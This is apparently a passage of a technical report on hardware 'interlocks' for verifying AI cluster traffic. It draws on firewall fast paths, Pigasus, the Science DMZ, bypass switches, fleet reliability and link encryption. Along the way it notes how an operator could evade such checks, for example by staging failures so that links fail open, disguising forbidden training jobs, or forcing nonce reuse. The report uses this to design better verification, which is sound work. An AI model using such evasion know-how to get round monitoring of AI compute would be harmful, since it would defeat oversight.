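A firewall that tracks connections can avoid most of its work by checking each connection against its rules only once. A slow path, often in software, checks the first packet and, if the rules allow it, records the connection in a table. The remaining packets take a fast path, where the hardware only has to find the connection in that table.

Commercial firewalls use dedicated chips to reach line rate. Fortinet's *FortiGate 3500G Series* (2026), a data sheet, describes an inline network processor and a separate content processor that helps with decryption and pattern matching. Each second, the firewall can forward 630 million packets but accept only 1.1 million new connections. According to Fortinet's *FortiGate 3800G Series*, an extra licence for that larger model moves connection setup into hardware and raises the limit from 1.11 million to 7 million.

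Attackers can exploit this difference. Requests for 1.1 million connections per second take up about 0.74 Gb/s, so an attacker could in principle keep the slow path fully occupied using a small part of the link's capacity. Firewalls have defences against these floods, such as limits on each source, but the limits can also affect legitimate users.

A fast path also assumes that a connection will continue as it began. *FSNIC* (O'Cuill, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with machine learning. Its detector ignores the content of packets and classifies a connection as harmless or malicious using the number of packets in each direction, their lengths and certain header flags over eight packets. It then applies the same verdict to the packets that follow. An attacker who knew this could behave normally for eight packets before starting the attack.

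The classification takes 6 nanoseconds and uses a very small part of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. On two standard collections of recorded traffic, the detector was right in 97.7 and 96.4 per cent of cases. It missed 1.5 per cent of the attacks in the first collection and 7.1 per cent in the second, and it also flagged 3 per cent of the harmless connections in the first. These results come from simulation, and O'Cuill and colleagues have not yet tested the design on live traffic. An earlier FPGA design they list was right about 99.8 per cent of the time but could process only 1.9 million packets per second, compared with 500 million for theirs.

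### Pigasus

Full content inspection at 100 Gb/s became possible on a single server in 2020. *Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server* (Zhao, Sadok and colleagues, 2020) describes Pigasus, a system that searches for more than 10,000 attack signatures in over 100,000 simultaneous connections. The team compared it with Snort, a widely used program for the same task. In a demonstration video, *snort_baseline.mp4* (2020), they increased the traffic until Snort began to lose packets, at about 0.8 Gb/s on one processor core. At that rate, Snort would need 125 cores to handle 100 Gb/s.

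The obvious remedy is to move Snort's slowest task to an accelerator. A blog summary of the paper, *Achieving 100Gbps intrusion prevention on a single server* (2020), explains why this falls short. Searching for strings takes more of Snort's time than any other single task, but an infinitely fast accelerator for it would raise throughput by only 85 per cent, because the other tasks together take more than half of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave most of the work to an FPGA and left the processor in a supporting role:

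1. The FPGA puts the packets of each connection in order, with a fast path for packets that arrive in sequence and a slower one for the rest.
2. A series of filters on the FPGA looks for strings that occur in the signatures. The first filters are cheap and examine everything, while the later ones need more memory but receive much less traffic.
3. Packets that match nothing leave immediately. About 5 per cent may match a signature, and these go to the processor, which checks the complete signature and decides whether to forward them.

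Memory was the main constraint. The FPGA had 16 megabytes of fast memory, and a direct copy of the best software method would have needed about 25. The staged filters needed 2. They can be this small because they are allowed to flag some harmless traffic, which the processor then clears. *Deep Packet Inspection in FPGAs via Approximate Nondeterministic Automata* (2019) uses the same principle. Its simplified state machines match everything that the exact ones would, plus some harmless traffic, and software does the final check if the exact version does not fit on the chip.

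Zhao and colleagues tested Pigasus on a variety of recorded traffic. It needed five processor cores on average, but only one for the recording in another of their videos, *pigasus* (2020). It used 1/38 as much power as a system without an FPGA.

These savings depend on the traffic. The fast path handles 25 million packets per second, which fills the link only if packets average at least 500 bytes. With the smallest frames, Pigasus would keep up with about 17 Gb/s. Attackers could also slow down the path for out-of-order packets by sending many of them, according to notes on the paper on HackMD, also titled *Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server*. They could probably overload the processor too, by filling packets with strings from the signatures so that far more than 5 per cent need the final check.

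Doubling the speed was difficult. In *Rosebud* (2022), a framework for building such devices, the first attempt at a 200 Gb/s version did not fit on the FPGA, and the Pigasus team confirmed that memory had limited them too. Changing the signatures in the original design also required loading a new configuration onto the chip. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024), Fidas, a later FPGA design, has higher throughput and lower latency than Pigasus.

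### Filtering and inspection in current firewalls

Some commercial firewalls now inspect content faster than Pigasus did, but they all filter headers much faster than they inspect content. The table gives published maximum speeds in Gb/s. "Threat protection" combines filtering, intrusion prevention, application recognition and malware scanning. The 4800F figures come from a reseller, Network Devices Inc. The SRX4700's filtering speed comes from Juniper Networks' *SRX4700 Firewall Datasheet*, and its intrusion prevention speed comes from another reseller's page, Touchpoint's *Juniper SRX4700 Next-Generation Firewall*.

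| Firewall | Filtering, large packets | Filtering, smallest packets | Intrusion prevention | Threat protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortinet 3500G | 595 | 420 | 125 | 105 |
| Fortinet 3800G | 795 | 453 | 250 | 200 |
| Fortinet 4800F | 3,100 | 930 | – | 75 |
| Juniper SRX4700 | 1,400 | – | 110 | – |

Threat protection runs at less than a fifth of the filtering speed on the 3500G and about a fortieth on the 4800F. The network processor filters a packet by reading a few dozen bytes of header, however long the packet is. Inspection is slower because the firewall has to store and reorder the data, pass it to other chips and examine every byte. Encrypted traffic adds further work. When the 3500G intercepts encrypted web connections, it can open about 112,000 per second, a tenth of its normal rate.

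Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Fortinet measured filtering with packets of uniform size, but measured inspection with a mix of business traffic and logging switched on.

A Rubin accelerator's network connection carries about 3,600 Gb/s in both directions combined, so even the 4800F could not quite filter one accelerator's traffic. The slower 3800G draws about 1,500 watts on average, more than the 1,200 watts of heat that Petrie and Aarne's enclosure would have to release for a whole chip. An interlock could be far smaller and more efficient than these general-purpose machines, but only if it applies a simple rule.

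### The Science DMZ

A firewall can slow a link badly even when its rated capacity is sufficient. Research laboratories found this when they began exchanging very large files, and many moved those transfers off the firewalled path. *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) describes this arrangement, which is named after the "demilitarised zone" that companies set up at the edge of their networks.

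The cause lies in TCP, the protocol that most file transfers use. TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, slows down sharply and then speeds up again gradually. According to a formula that Dart and colleagues quote, the speed of one connection is at most

(segment size ÷ round-trip time) × (1 ÷ √loss rate),

where a segment is the data in one packet. In 2012 a faulty card in a router on the US Energy Department's research network was dropping one packet in 22,000. The card itself lost only about 450 kilobits per second out of 10 Gb/s. But for segments of 1,460 bytes and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum of about 35 megabits per second (Mb/s), less than a two-hundredth of the link's speed. At a round trip of one millisecond, the maximum is about 1.7 Gb/s, so users nearby may hardly notice the fault. Some newer versions of TCP tolerate losses better.

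Firewalls cause similar losses because many combine slower processors whose speeds add up to that of the link. This works well for an office, where the firewall can spread thousands of small connections across the processors. A large transfer is a single connection, so one processor has to handle it, and the data comes in bursts. A server that averages 200 Mb/s through a 1 Gb/s port sends short bursts at nearly 1 Gb/s, with pauses in between. If a burst arrives faster than the processor can handle it and the buffer is small, the firewall drops packets.

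The US weather agency NOAA needed to move 170 terabytes of past forecasts from a computing centre in California to Colorado. Data arrived at 1 to 2 megabytes per second through a server behind NOAA's firewall, so the transfer would have taken about three to five years. NOAA then built a path without the firewall and moved a first batch of 239.5 gigabytes at about 395 megabytes per second, fast enough to transfer all 170 terabytes in five days. Removing the firewall may not explain the whole improvement, because NOAA also installed a dedicated server and new transfer software.

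At Pennsylvania State University, the firewall slowed transfers without losing any packets. One of its security settings altered a header field in which the receiver announces how much data it can accept, which limited every connection to 64 kilobytes per round trip. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, transfers ran at about 50 Mb/s over 1 Gb/s connections. After engineers switched the setting off, incoming transfers became nearly five times as fast and outgoing ones nearly twelve times as fast. Handley and colleagues had warned that devices that rewrite traffic can cause such problems.

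Laboratories that adopted the Science DMZ replaced the firewall with several simpler controls:

- Routers check each packet against a list of permitted addresses and ports, which they can do at line rate.
- Dedicated servers handle the transfers and run almost no other software, so attackers have fewer programs to exploit.
- Intrusion detection systems watch the traffic without holding it up.
- Test computers continually measure losses and speed, because faults like that of the router card can go unnoticed for months.

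Dart and colleagues argue that this gives up very little security. When scientists asked for permission to send data through a firewall, its administrators usually wanted to know only the addresses and ports, and a router can check those just as well. Dart and colleagues also mention a compromise in which a detection system examines the start of each connection and then lets the rest bypass the firewall.

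Traffic between accelerators is more like these transfers than like office traffic, because it consists of large bursts between a few known endpoints. A firewall made of many slow processors would therefore be a poor model for an interlock. But the laboratories could rely on simple checks because they controlled the servers at the ends and wanted them to be secure. A verifier could not assume the same of accelerators that the prover programs.

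### Rules that fit the time available

A device can enforce a rule at full speed if each packet requires a small, fixed amount of work and very little memory of earlier packets. It can check fields at fixed positions, compare the sender and receiver with a list, and count packets and bytes. It can also overwrite header fields, which closes some covert channels. Singh and colleagues describe NetWarden, a switch program that overwrites the fields attackers commonly use.

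On an AI link, such a device could enforce a list of which accelerators may communicate, or cap the data that two groups exchange. With 4,096-byte packets, a Rubin accelerator's network connection delivers one packet in each direction about every 18 nanoseconds, a lower packet rate than a 100 Gb/s link reaches with the smallest frames. An operator could instead send the smallest frames, one every 0.4 nanoseconds, so the interlock would also need to enforce a minimum packet size or limit the number of packets.

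Checking what the accelerators are computing takes much more work. At 1 GHz, a chip on this connection would have to process 225 bytes per clock cycle in each direction and relate them to what other accelerators are doing. Pigasus achieved something comparable only by dismissing 95 per cent of packets after a test that takes little computation. That depends on most traffic being plainly harmless, but an operator with something to hide would make a forbidden job look as much like a permitted one as possible. The device could copy a random sample of the traffic at full speed for a slower machine to examine later. This can show that an operator broke a rule, but it cannot enforce a limit, because the data has already passed.

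## What happens to the link when an inline device fails?

Designers of an inline device have to decide whether it fails open, so that traffic continues unchecked, or fails closed, so that traffic stops. The choice usually depends on which would hurt the owner more.

Encryptors normally fail closed, because failing open would send secrets over the link in readable form. Failing open would not keep the link working either, since the encryptor at the far end expects ciphertext. A data diode also stops carrying data when it loses power, because its light source goes dark. But owners often set an intrusion prevention appliance, which searches traffic for attacks and blocks them, to fail open. Most of the traffic is legitimate, and a company loses business as soon as it loses its connection, whereas an hour without inspection may do no harm.

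According to Cisco's *Configure an Inline Set*, its firewalls by default pass traffic without inspection while Snort, the software that inspects it, is restarting, for instance after certain configuration changes. But they drop traffic when Snort is too busy to keep up. This seems sensible, because an outsider can cause an overload more easily than a restart. However, Snort inspects only new connections after it restarts, so a connection that an attacker opened during the restart may remain uninspected for as long as it lasts.

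### The bypass switch

A setting in the firewall's software is no help if the whole machine crashes or loses power. Many owners therefore add a bypass switch, a simpler device with two ports for the network and two for the appliance. Niagara Networks' *Dual-Protection Bypass* describes how one works:

1. In normal operation, the switch sends traffic from the network through the appliance and back to the network. It also sends small test packets, called heartbeats, through the appliance.
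2. As long as the heartbeats return, the switch treats the appliance as working.
3. If a set number of heartbeats fail to return, the switch connects the two network ports directly, and traffic goes around the appliance.
4. The switch keeps sending heartbeats to the appliance. Once enough of them return, it restores the original path.
5. If the switch itself loses power, an optical relay joins the two network fibres. The relay stays in that position after power returns, until heartbeats show that the appliance is forwarding again.

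On copper cables, an electrical relay does the same job. Citrix's *Ethernet Bypass* describes a relay that closes when the appliance fails, making the appliance act like a plain cable.

Most of the delay comes from detecting the failure. In an example from Net Optics' *iBypass HD User Manual*, the switch sends one heartbeat per second and reacts after three misses, so traffic can stop for about three seconds. Cubro's *Optical Bypass SM Data Sheet* (2020) lists only 0.4 milliseconds for moving the light to another path. But the equipment on either side may then have to renegotiate the connection or recalculate its routes, and Cisco's *Hardware bypass switchover* warns that traffic can be interrupted for several seconds.

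A returning heartbeat proves that the appliance forwards packets, but not that it inspects them. In *FirePOWER 4140 Inline Set*, a thread on Cisco's support forum, a user called reheindel describes a firewall that forwarded heartbeats without passing them to Snort. When Snort failed, the firewall blocked ordinary traffic, as configured, but the heartbeats kept returning and the bypass never started. If the owner had configured the firewall to fail open, the heartbeats would still have returned while it inspected nothing. To test an interlock, a verifier would need to also send packets that it should block and check that they do not come back.

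Failing open also gives attackers a reason to break the appliance. Anyone who can crash it may remove the check, and sometimes an overload is enough. Forcepoint's *Bypass traffic on overload on Single Engines* describes an optional mode in which a busy firewall inspects fewer connections, so some traffic may pass without any access control. Whoever controls the bypass switch doesn't need to cause a failure. Net Optics' switch has a maintenance command that sends traffic around the appliance at any time. Owners who prefer to fail closed can set the switch to stop traffic during a bypass.

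### Spare devices and shared faults

With a second appliance, an owner can keep both the connection and the check when one appliance fails. In Keysight's *iBypass 100G*, either a standby appliance takes over from the active one, or two appliances share the traffic and each can continue alone. Sharing works only if each appliance can handle the full load. A second appliance cannot always be combined with hardware bypass. For example, Cisco does not support hardware bypass with a high-availability pair on one series of firewalls.

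If each of two appliances is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year, both should be out at once for only about 30 seconds a year. This holds only if their failures are independent, which they may not be if both appliances run the same software and so share its bugs.

An outage at Cloudflare shows how quickly a shared fault can spread. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were increasing the amount of each web request that its firewall examines, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off. That change reached every server within seconds and triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. About 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. More servers running the same software would not have helped, but the company's newer software, written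 in a different programming language, did not have the bug.

Cloudflare has since changed how its systems fail. Its *Code Orange* calls the preferred option "fail stale", meaning that a system that can't read a new configuration keeps using the last one that worked. If there is no working configuration to fall back on, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. The bot-detection system, which caused a longer outage in November 2025, now fails open. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes in stages, so that a bad one affects few customers before monitoring catches it.

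Maintenance needs the same care. In September 2025, the Australian telephone company Optus and its contractor Nokia upgraded a firewall using a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls, according to RNZ (2025). Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the outage lasted 14 hours and that about 75 per cent of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed. Reports have linked the outage to several deaths.

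### The pressure to stay online

Surveys do not seem to have measured how often owners choose to fail open, but some have covered similar trade-offs. In an older survey of 169 managers of intrusion prevention systems, reported by TahawulTech, the share who placed the system inline ranged from about 55 to 91 per cent, depending on the manufacturer. The manufacturer with the highest share had paid for the survey. Managers who did not place the system inline cited reliability, speed, delay and false alarms. In a 2014 survey of 504 IT professionals, reported by SecurityWeek, 32 per cent admitted turning off firewall functions because the functions slowed the network.

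An outage adds to this pressure. After Cloudflare's November failure, Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber advised organisations to ask which protections they had turned off or bypassed, and for how long (Krebs on Security, 2025). If owners turn off or bypass devices they bought to protect themselves, the operator of an AI cluster will probably be quicker to do so with a device that serves someone else.

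### Failures in a fleet of 100,000

A device that almost never fails on its own will fail often in a large fleet. Gedrojc gives the Fort Fox diode a mean time between failures of 785,697 hours, or almost 90 years, with a redundant power supply. If 100,000 independent devices were equally reliable, one would fail on average every

785,697 hours ÷ 100,000 ≈ 7.9 hours,

which is about 1,100 failures a year.

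The 90-year figure is a prediction from a US military handbook, which adds up the parts' expected failure rates and assumes that those rates stay constant. In practice parts wear out, so the figure does not mean that a diode lasts 90 years. The prediction is also for 25 °C, while an interlock would sit next to a chip that gives off more than a kilowatt of heat. The diode has no software, so the figure is weak evidence about the reliability of a device that runs code and manages keys.

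Real failures are often not independent either. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes interruptions to a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. A single firmware bug made many storage drives stop accepting data. Corrupted or invalid numbers caused another 37 interruptions, all of which Meta traced to seven machines.

### What one more device would cost a training job

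Since the chips in a training run usually wait for each other at every step, a single stalled link can halt the whole job. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. They instead divide the GPUs into groups and restart only the group with the fault, which shortens the stall to 3 minutes.

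The table shows what happens to such a job with one inline device per GPU, assuming each device failure stops the job for as long as any other failure does. The five-year figure comes from an estimate for ordinary network links that *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) quotes.

| Mean time between failures of each device | Time between all failures | Time left for training, 10-minute stalls | Time left for training, 3-minute stalls |
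|---|---|---|---|
| No inline devices | 18 minutes | 44% | 83% |
| 785,697 hours (Fort Fox diode) | 17.3 minutes | 42% | 83% |
| 5 years | 10.7 minutes | 6% | 72% |

The calculation is slightly optimistic, since it gives 83 per cent for the 3-minute stalls and Salpekar and colleagues report 80. Even so, an interlock as reliable as the diode would slow the job very little, while one with a mean time between failures of five years could make the job almost impossible to run if each failure required a full restart. If each GPU needed devices on several links, failures would rise in proportion to the number of devices.

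A bypass switch might not save the training job. *Leto* (2026), a study of recovery from training failures, notes that a temporary link outage can leave programs stuck even after the connection returns, so they need a restart anyway. A bypass can take several seconds, so the operator may lose both the device's check and the training time. Failures that don't produce a clear error also waste time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a software bug that kept network card failures from being reported, so jobs hung until they timed out.

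An interlock could also slow down without failing. Ferrero and colleagues simulated a 16-GPU system in which one GPU's link lost 50 to 88 per cent of its capacity. With a fixed communication plan, the whole exchange slowed to the speed of that link. An interlock would therefore also need to report its own speed, because rules for failing open or closed don't cover a slowdown.

Redundant paths are more promising. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest training runs. These networks split each network card's connection into four or eight smaller links to separate switches, and the card spreads its packets across all of them. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical component repeatedly interrupted four links on four servers. Throughput fell by about 25 per cent for a minute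 and then recovered, and the job did not crash.

An interlock on each of these smaller links could fail closed without stopping the job. But an interlock between the accelerator and its network card would be a single point of failure, like the card's own optical transceiver, whose faults still crash jobs in Araujo and colleagues' network. Separate interlocks would also make it harder to cap the data that two groups exchange, because each would count only part of the traffic. The interlocks would have to share a running total, or each would need its own part of the cap. Every backup path would also need an interlock, or the network would automatically route traffic around the check.

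### Lost compute or lost enforcement

If 100,000 interlocks were in use, each as reliable as the diode and designed to fail open, and each repair took a day, an average of about three links would be unchecked at any time. This would hardly affect a rule against large training runs, which need thousands of links. It would matter much more if the interlocks were protecting secrets, because a terabyte of model weights could leave through one Rubin accelerator's network connection in about five seconds.

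The average of three covers only accidental failures. An operator who benefits from an unchecked link can cause failures on purpose, and then the number of unchecked links depends on how many failures the verifier tolerates. If the interlocks fail closed, the operator loses compute by breaking them and gains nothing. But anyone else who can make them fail can shut down the cluster, so the operator has reason to object to a design that outsiders can control remotely.

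A device used only for verification does not need to be able to stop traffic. For some links inside a data centre, Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes optical splitters, which send part of the light to monitoring equipment. If that equipment fails, the link keeps working, but the verifier has a gap in the evidence. For the data centre's outside connection, Cankaya prefers active taps, which receive and resend all traffic, because they can remove covert channels. If an active tap fails, it could cut off a group of 256 GPUs that earns about 100,000 dollars a day, so it has to be at least as reliable as the network.

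A binding limit has to fail closed eventually, but not always immediately. If an interlock needed regular permission from a verifier, a missed renewal could stop a compliant job, much as expired login credentials crashed a run described in *Beam Model Technical Report*. The interlock could instead keep enforcing its last valid rule for a day while staff fixed the problem, as in Cloudflare's "fail stale". An operator who broke off the agreement would gain one more day under the old rule, which is little compared with a months-long training run. The operator would still need spare devices, because a broken interlock could not enforce any rule.

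## Why did link encryption move from separate boxes into network chips?

When operators encrypt fast links inside data centres, they now usually have the chips at both ends do it, so they need no spare encryptors. A separate encryptor uses far more space and power than the same cipher on a chip, and no separate encryptor is nearly fast enough for the links between accelerators. The drawback for a verifier is that the chip's maker then also makes the security device.

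### Four decades of separate encryptors

The KG-84A encrypted at most 256 kilobits per second. The table shows when later encryptors reached higher speeds, and when the Ethernet standard for each speed appeared. The TACLANE models come from General Dynamics and the KG-142 from its competitor Viasat. All speeds are for one direction.

| Speed | Encryptor | Year | Ethernet standard | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
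| 10 Mb/s | TACLANE-Classic | 2000 | 1983 | 17 years |
| 100 Mb/s | TACLANE-E100 | about 2001 | 1995 | about 6 years |
| 1 Gb/s | TACLANE-GigE | about 2005 | 1998 | about 7 years |
| 10 Gb/s | TACLANE-10G | 2015 | 2002 | 13 years |
| 100 Gb/s | Viasat KG-142 | 2017 | 2010 | 7 years |
| 400 Gb/s | TACLANE-ES400 | 2024 (certification unclear) | 2017 | 7 years |

The first three dates come from a timeline by General Dynamics Mission Systems, the division that makes the TACLANE series. The timeline lists the 10 Gb/s model under 2014, but General Dynamics (2015) announced its certification in April 2015. Via Satellite's *ViaSat Delivers NSA-Certified Ethernet Encryptor* (2017) reported the certification of the KG-142.

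The two longest lags are partly due to the choice of devices. The military had network encryptors such as BLACKER before the first TACLANE, and the TACLANE-10G was specifically for encrypting internet packets. General Dynamics also made a certified 40 Gb/s encryptor, the KG-530, for SONET, an older standard for telephone companies' optical lines. It was up to four times as fast as existing encryptors, according to Shephard Media's *General Dynamics' NSA-certified encryptor update*. The usual lag of six or seven years probably includes some time for NSA approval.

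The 400 Gb/s module may not have that approval yet. In 2022 General Dynamics announced an NSA contract for a "certifiable" encryptor at this speed, and General Dynamics Mission Systems (2024) listed the module among that year's products. But the company's 2026 product page, *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*, describes it only as compliant with the NSA's specification for Ethernet encryptors. The operator training advertised there covers the 10 and 100 Gb/s models but not the 400. By contrast, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) states that the NSA has certified the 10 Gb/s Ethernet model for Top Secret information. Viasat's 100 Gb/s model therefore seems to be the fastest separate encryptor with a publicly confirmed certification. According to Viasat (2021), it became the first device to meet the same NSA specification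 in 2021.

Commercial Ethernet has meanwhile moved to higher speeds. The standard for 800 Gb/s dates from February 2024, and the one for 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) was still in ballot in August 2026, according to a message from D'Ambrosia (2026) to the engineers working on it.

The fastest encryptors do a simpler job than slower ones. General Dynamics still describes its 10 Gb/s model as the fastest HAIPE in *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor*. A HAIPE has to wrap each packet in a new one that can cross any IP network. The 100 and 400 Gb/s devices encrypt Ethernet frames, usually between a few known sites, and work only where an Ethernet service connects those sites. Their job has to be simpler because the smallest frames can arrive every 1.7 nanoseconds at 400 Gb/s.

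### Thirty encryptors for one accelerator

An H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions. In one direction, this is

900 GB/s ÷ 2 × 8 bits per byte = 3,600 Gb/s,

as much as nine 400 Gb/s modules can encrypt. NVIDIA first announced 3.6 TB/s for a Rubin chip but has since lowered the figure to 3 TB/s, which comes to 12,000 Gb/s in each direction, or 30 modules. General Dynamics fits two modules into a chassis one rack unit high, so each Rubin chip would need 15 chassis. The 72 chips in one Vera Rubin rack would need 1,080, enough to fill more than 20 racks, and the other end of each link would need encryptors too.

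This comparison covers only speed, because the modules encrypt Ethernet frames and NVLink is a different protocol. Manufacturers often add both directions together, so it is easy to be off by a factor of two. For instance, the 1.6 Tb/s that General Dynamics advertised for its chassis is the total for two modules, each running at 400 Gb/s in each direction.

The speed of separate encryptors rose from 10 Mb/s in 2000 to 400 Gb/s in 2024, doubling about every 19 months, while NVLink's speed per chip doubled about every 28 months between the H100 and Rubin. But at those rates, a single encryptor module would still need more than 20 years to match the NVLink speed of a single Rubin chip.

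Power is as big an obstacle as space. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Compare TACLANE Encryptors* lists 210 watts for the TACLANE-10G and 22.5 watts for the newer and simpler TACLANE-ES10, which also runs at 10 Gb/s. At the ES10's efficiency, encrypting one Rubin chip's NVLink traffic would take 27 kilowatts, more than 20 times the heat that Petrie and Aarne's enclosure would have to release for a whole chip. The larger modules are probably more efficient, since the power supplies and management electronics in one chassis can serve much more traffic.

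Much of a separate encryptor's power goes into tasks other than encryption. The device has to receive the signal from one cable, recover the data, and generate a new signal for the next. Military models also need separate red and black circuits. An encryption block inside a network card or accelerator avoids most of this because the data is already there in digital form. A separate box cannot be used on the link to high-bandwidth memory, because that link runs inside the accelerator's package.

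### Why AES-GCM is fast in hardware

MACsec and the newer protocols for AI links use AES-GCM, a method that both encrypts data and lets the receiver detect changes to it. AES is a cipher that scrambles a 16-byte block in a series of rounds, 14 of them with a 256-bit key. In AES-GCM, the data itself never passes through these rounds. The sender encrypts a counter instead and combines the result with the data:

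ciphertext block *i* = plaintext block *i* XOR AES(key, nonce, *i*).

The nonce is a number that the sender uses for only one message. XOR flips each plaintext bit where the AES output has a 1, and the receiver computes the same AES output and flips those bits back.

AES-GCM encrypts each block independently, so many circuits can work on one message at once. Older methods such as cipher block chaining mix each encrypted block into the next, so each block must wait for the one before it. With those methods, a circuit that completes one round per cycle at 1 GHz needs 14 cycles to encrypt 16 bytes, or about 9 Gb/s, and adding more circuits does not speed up that message. With AES-GCM, engineers can arrange the 14 rounds as a pipeline that accepts a new block every cycle, which raises the rate to 128 Gb/s. An H100's outgoing NVLink traffic would need about 29 of these pipelines and a Rubin chip's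 about 94, with the same number again for incoming traffic.

A firewall's search of packet contents is much harder to divide up than encryption, which is the main reason encryption reaches line rate on links where inspection is far too slow.

The delay is also small. Petrie and Aarne note that hardware can compute the AES output before the data arrives, leaving only the XOR. To let the receiver detect changes, the sender multiplies each encrypted block by a power of a secret value and adds the results to form a tag. Circuits can compute the terms of this sum in parallel, and the sender can transmit the tag after the data.

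The receiver should check a message's tag before acting on the message, so longer messages mean longer waits, which designers can avoid by keeping messages short. On UALink, an open standard for links between accelerators, a message carries either 64 or 640 bytes (Dingee, *Securing UALink in AI clusters with UALinkSec-compliant IP*, 2026). Even a 640-byte message takes only about 26 nanoseconds to arrive over a single 200 Gb/s lane.

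The main danger is using the same nonce twice with one key. An eavesdropper who records both messages can learn how their contents differ, and may recover the secret value used to compute the authentication tags and forge messages. Devices therefore number their messages and change the key before the numbers run out. MACsec originally used 32-bit numbers, which a 100 Gb/s link sending the smallest frames would use up in 29 seconds. The 64-bit numbers in a later version would last almost 4,000 years at that rate.

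If an interlock kept the same key after a restart but its counter went back to zero, an operator could force it to repeat nonces by switching the power off and on. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor generates a random session key when the accelerators form a group. A restarted interlock would have to generate a new key before it sent any data.

### What encryption would cost an accelerator

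Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power AES-GCM would need. They counted four operations in each of 14 rounds, or roughly 50 operations per byte, and added half as much again for authentication. Encrypting outgoing and decrypting incoming NVLink traffic would then take

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. By the same method, they arrived at 11 per cent for all traffic to high-bandwidth memory and 0.5 per cent for PCIe.

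These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100's peak rate of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second is for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers, and the circuits that do this cannot perform the rounds of AES. Encrypting in software on the accelerator would probably add much more than 3 per cent overhead, while a dedicated encryption circuit might add less.

For a Rubin chip, the same count gives 225 trillion operations per second, or 11 per cent of an H100's capacity. These operations probably use a smaller share of the chip's own capacity on Rubin than on the previous generation. According to VentureBeat, low-precision computing speed increased 2.5 times from Blackwell to Rubin, while NVLink's speed at most doubled.

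Encrypting an H100's link traffic on the chip would use an estimated 3% of its 700 watts, or about 21 watts. Enough TACLANE-ES10 encryptors for the same traffic would draw about 8,100 watts, nearly 400 times as much. Even if the on-chip estimate is ten times too low, building the encryption into the chip would save most of that power.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent with support from the top. If an interlock could not process all the traffic, they suggest authenticating a pseudo-random sample of it. This would catch persistent tampering at a fraction of the cost, but it would not keep the unencrypted traffic secret.

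### From the switch port to the accelerator

MACsec was relatively easy to build into network equipment because it protects one Ethernet link at a time. The encryption hardware sits in the switch chip, or in the physical-layer chip that turns data into signals for the cable. Each port holds the keys for its own link, so every switch along the route handles the data in readable form, as on early military networks that encrypted each line separately. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes a trend towards putting MACsec in the optical modules that plug into a port, at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s, mainly for lines between data centres.

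Military encryptors and commercial network chips have become more alike. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes the KG-142 as a MACsec device, so it differs from a switch with MACsec mainly in its construction and its approval for classified data.

Network cards can instead encrypt data all the way from one server to another, so the switches between them need no keys. Many cards do this with IPsec, at up to 800 Gb/s. But IPsec normally stores separate keys for each connection, and in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators one card might communicate with 99,999 others. Google designed the PSP protocol to avoid this. The receiving card derives each connection's key from a master key it holds and a number in the packet, so it does not need to store them all.

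Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks published in June 2025, borrows from both IPsec and PSP. It encrypts the contents of each packet but leaves the information used for routing and load balancing readable. According to Semiconductor Engineering, operators can also leave parts of other headers readable to help with debugging. Those readable parts then need the same scrutiny as the bypass built into a military encryptor.

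Amazon went further and designed its own cards, called Nitro. They handle networking and storage for the virtual machines that customers rent, and they hold the encryption keys where the server's main processor can't reach them. Petrie and Aarne cite Nitro as a model for an interlock because the card forms a hardware boundary around the machine it serves. But Amazon both designs and operates this boundary, so its customers have to trust Amazon.

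An extension called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects PCIe links inside the server, with keys in the ports at both ends. The H100 can also encrypt its PCIe traffic for confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. But this encryption relies partly on software on the host processor, which adds delay.

The links between accelerators were the last to get encryption. UALink's version, UALinkSec, encrypts requests and responses from one accelerator to another, so a compromised switch cannot read them. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne could report only that NVIDIA had suggested NVLink encryption might be possible on Blackwell. In the later Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA encrypts NVLink across all 72 GPUs and the links to the rack's 36 host processors.

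| Mechanism | Where the keys sit | Deployment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Ports of switches, network cards and some optical modules | Long established |
| IPsec in hardware | Network card; host software usually supplies the keys | Long established |
| PSP | Network card, with a master key for incoming traffic | In use at Google |
| Nitro | Amazon's own card | In use across Amazon's cloud |
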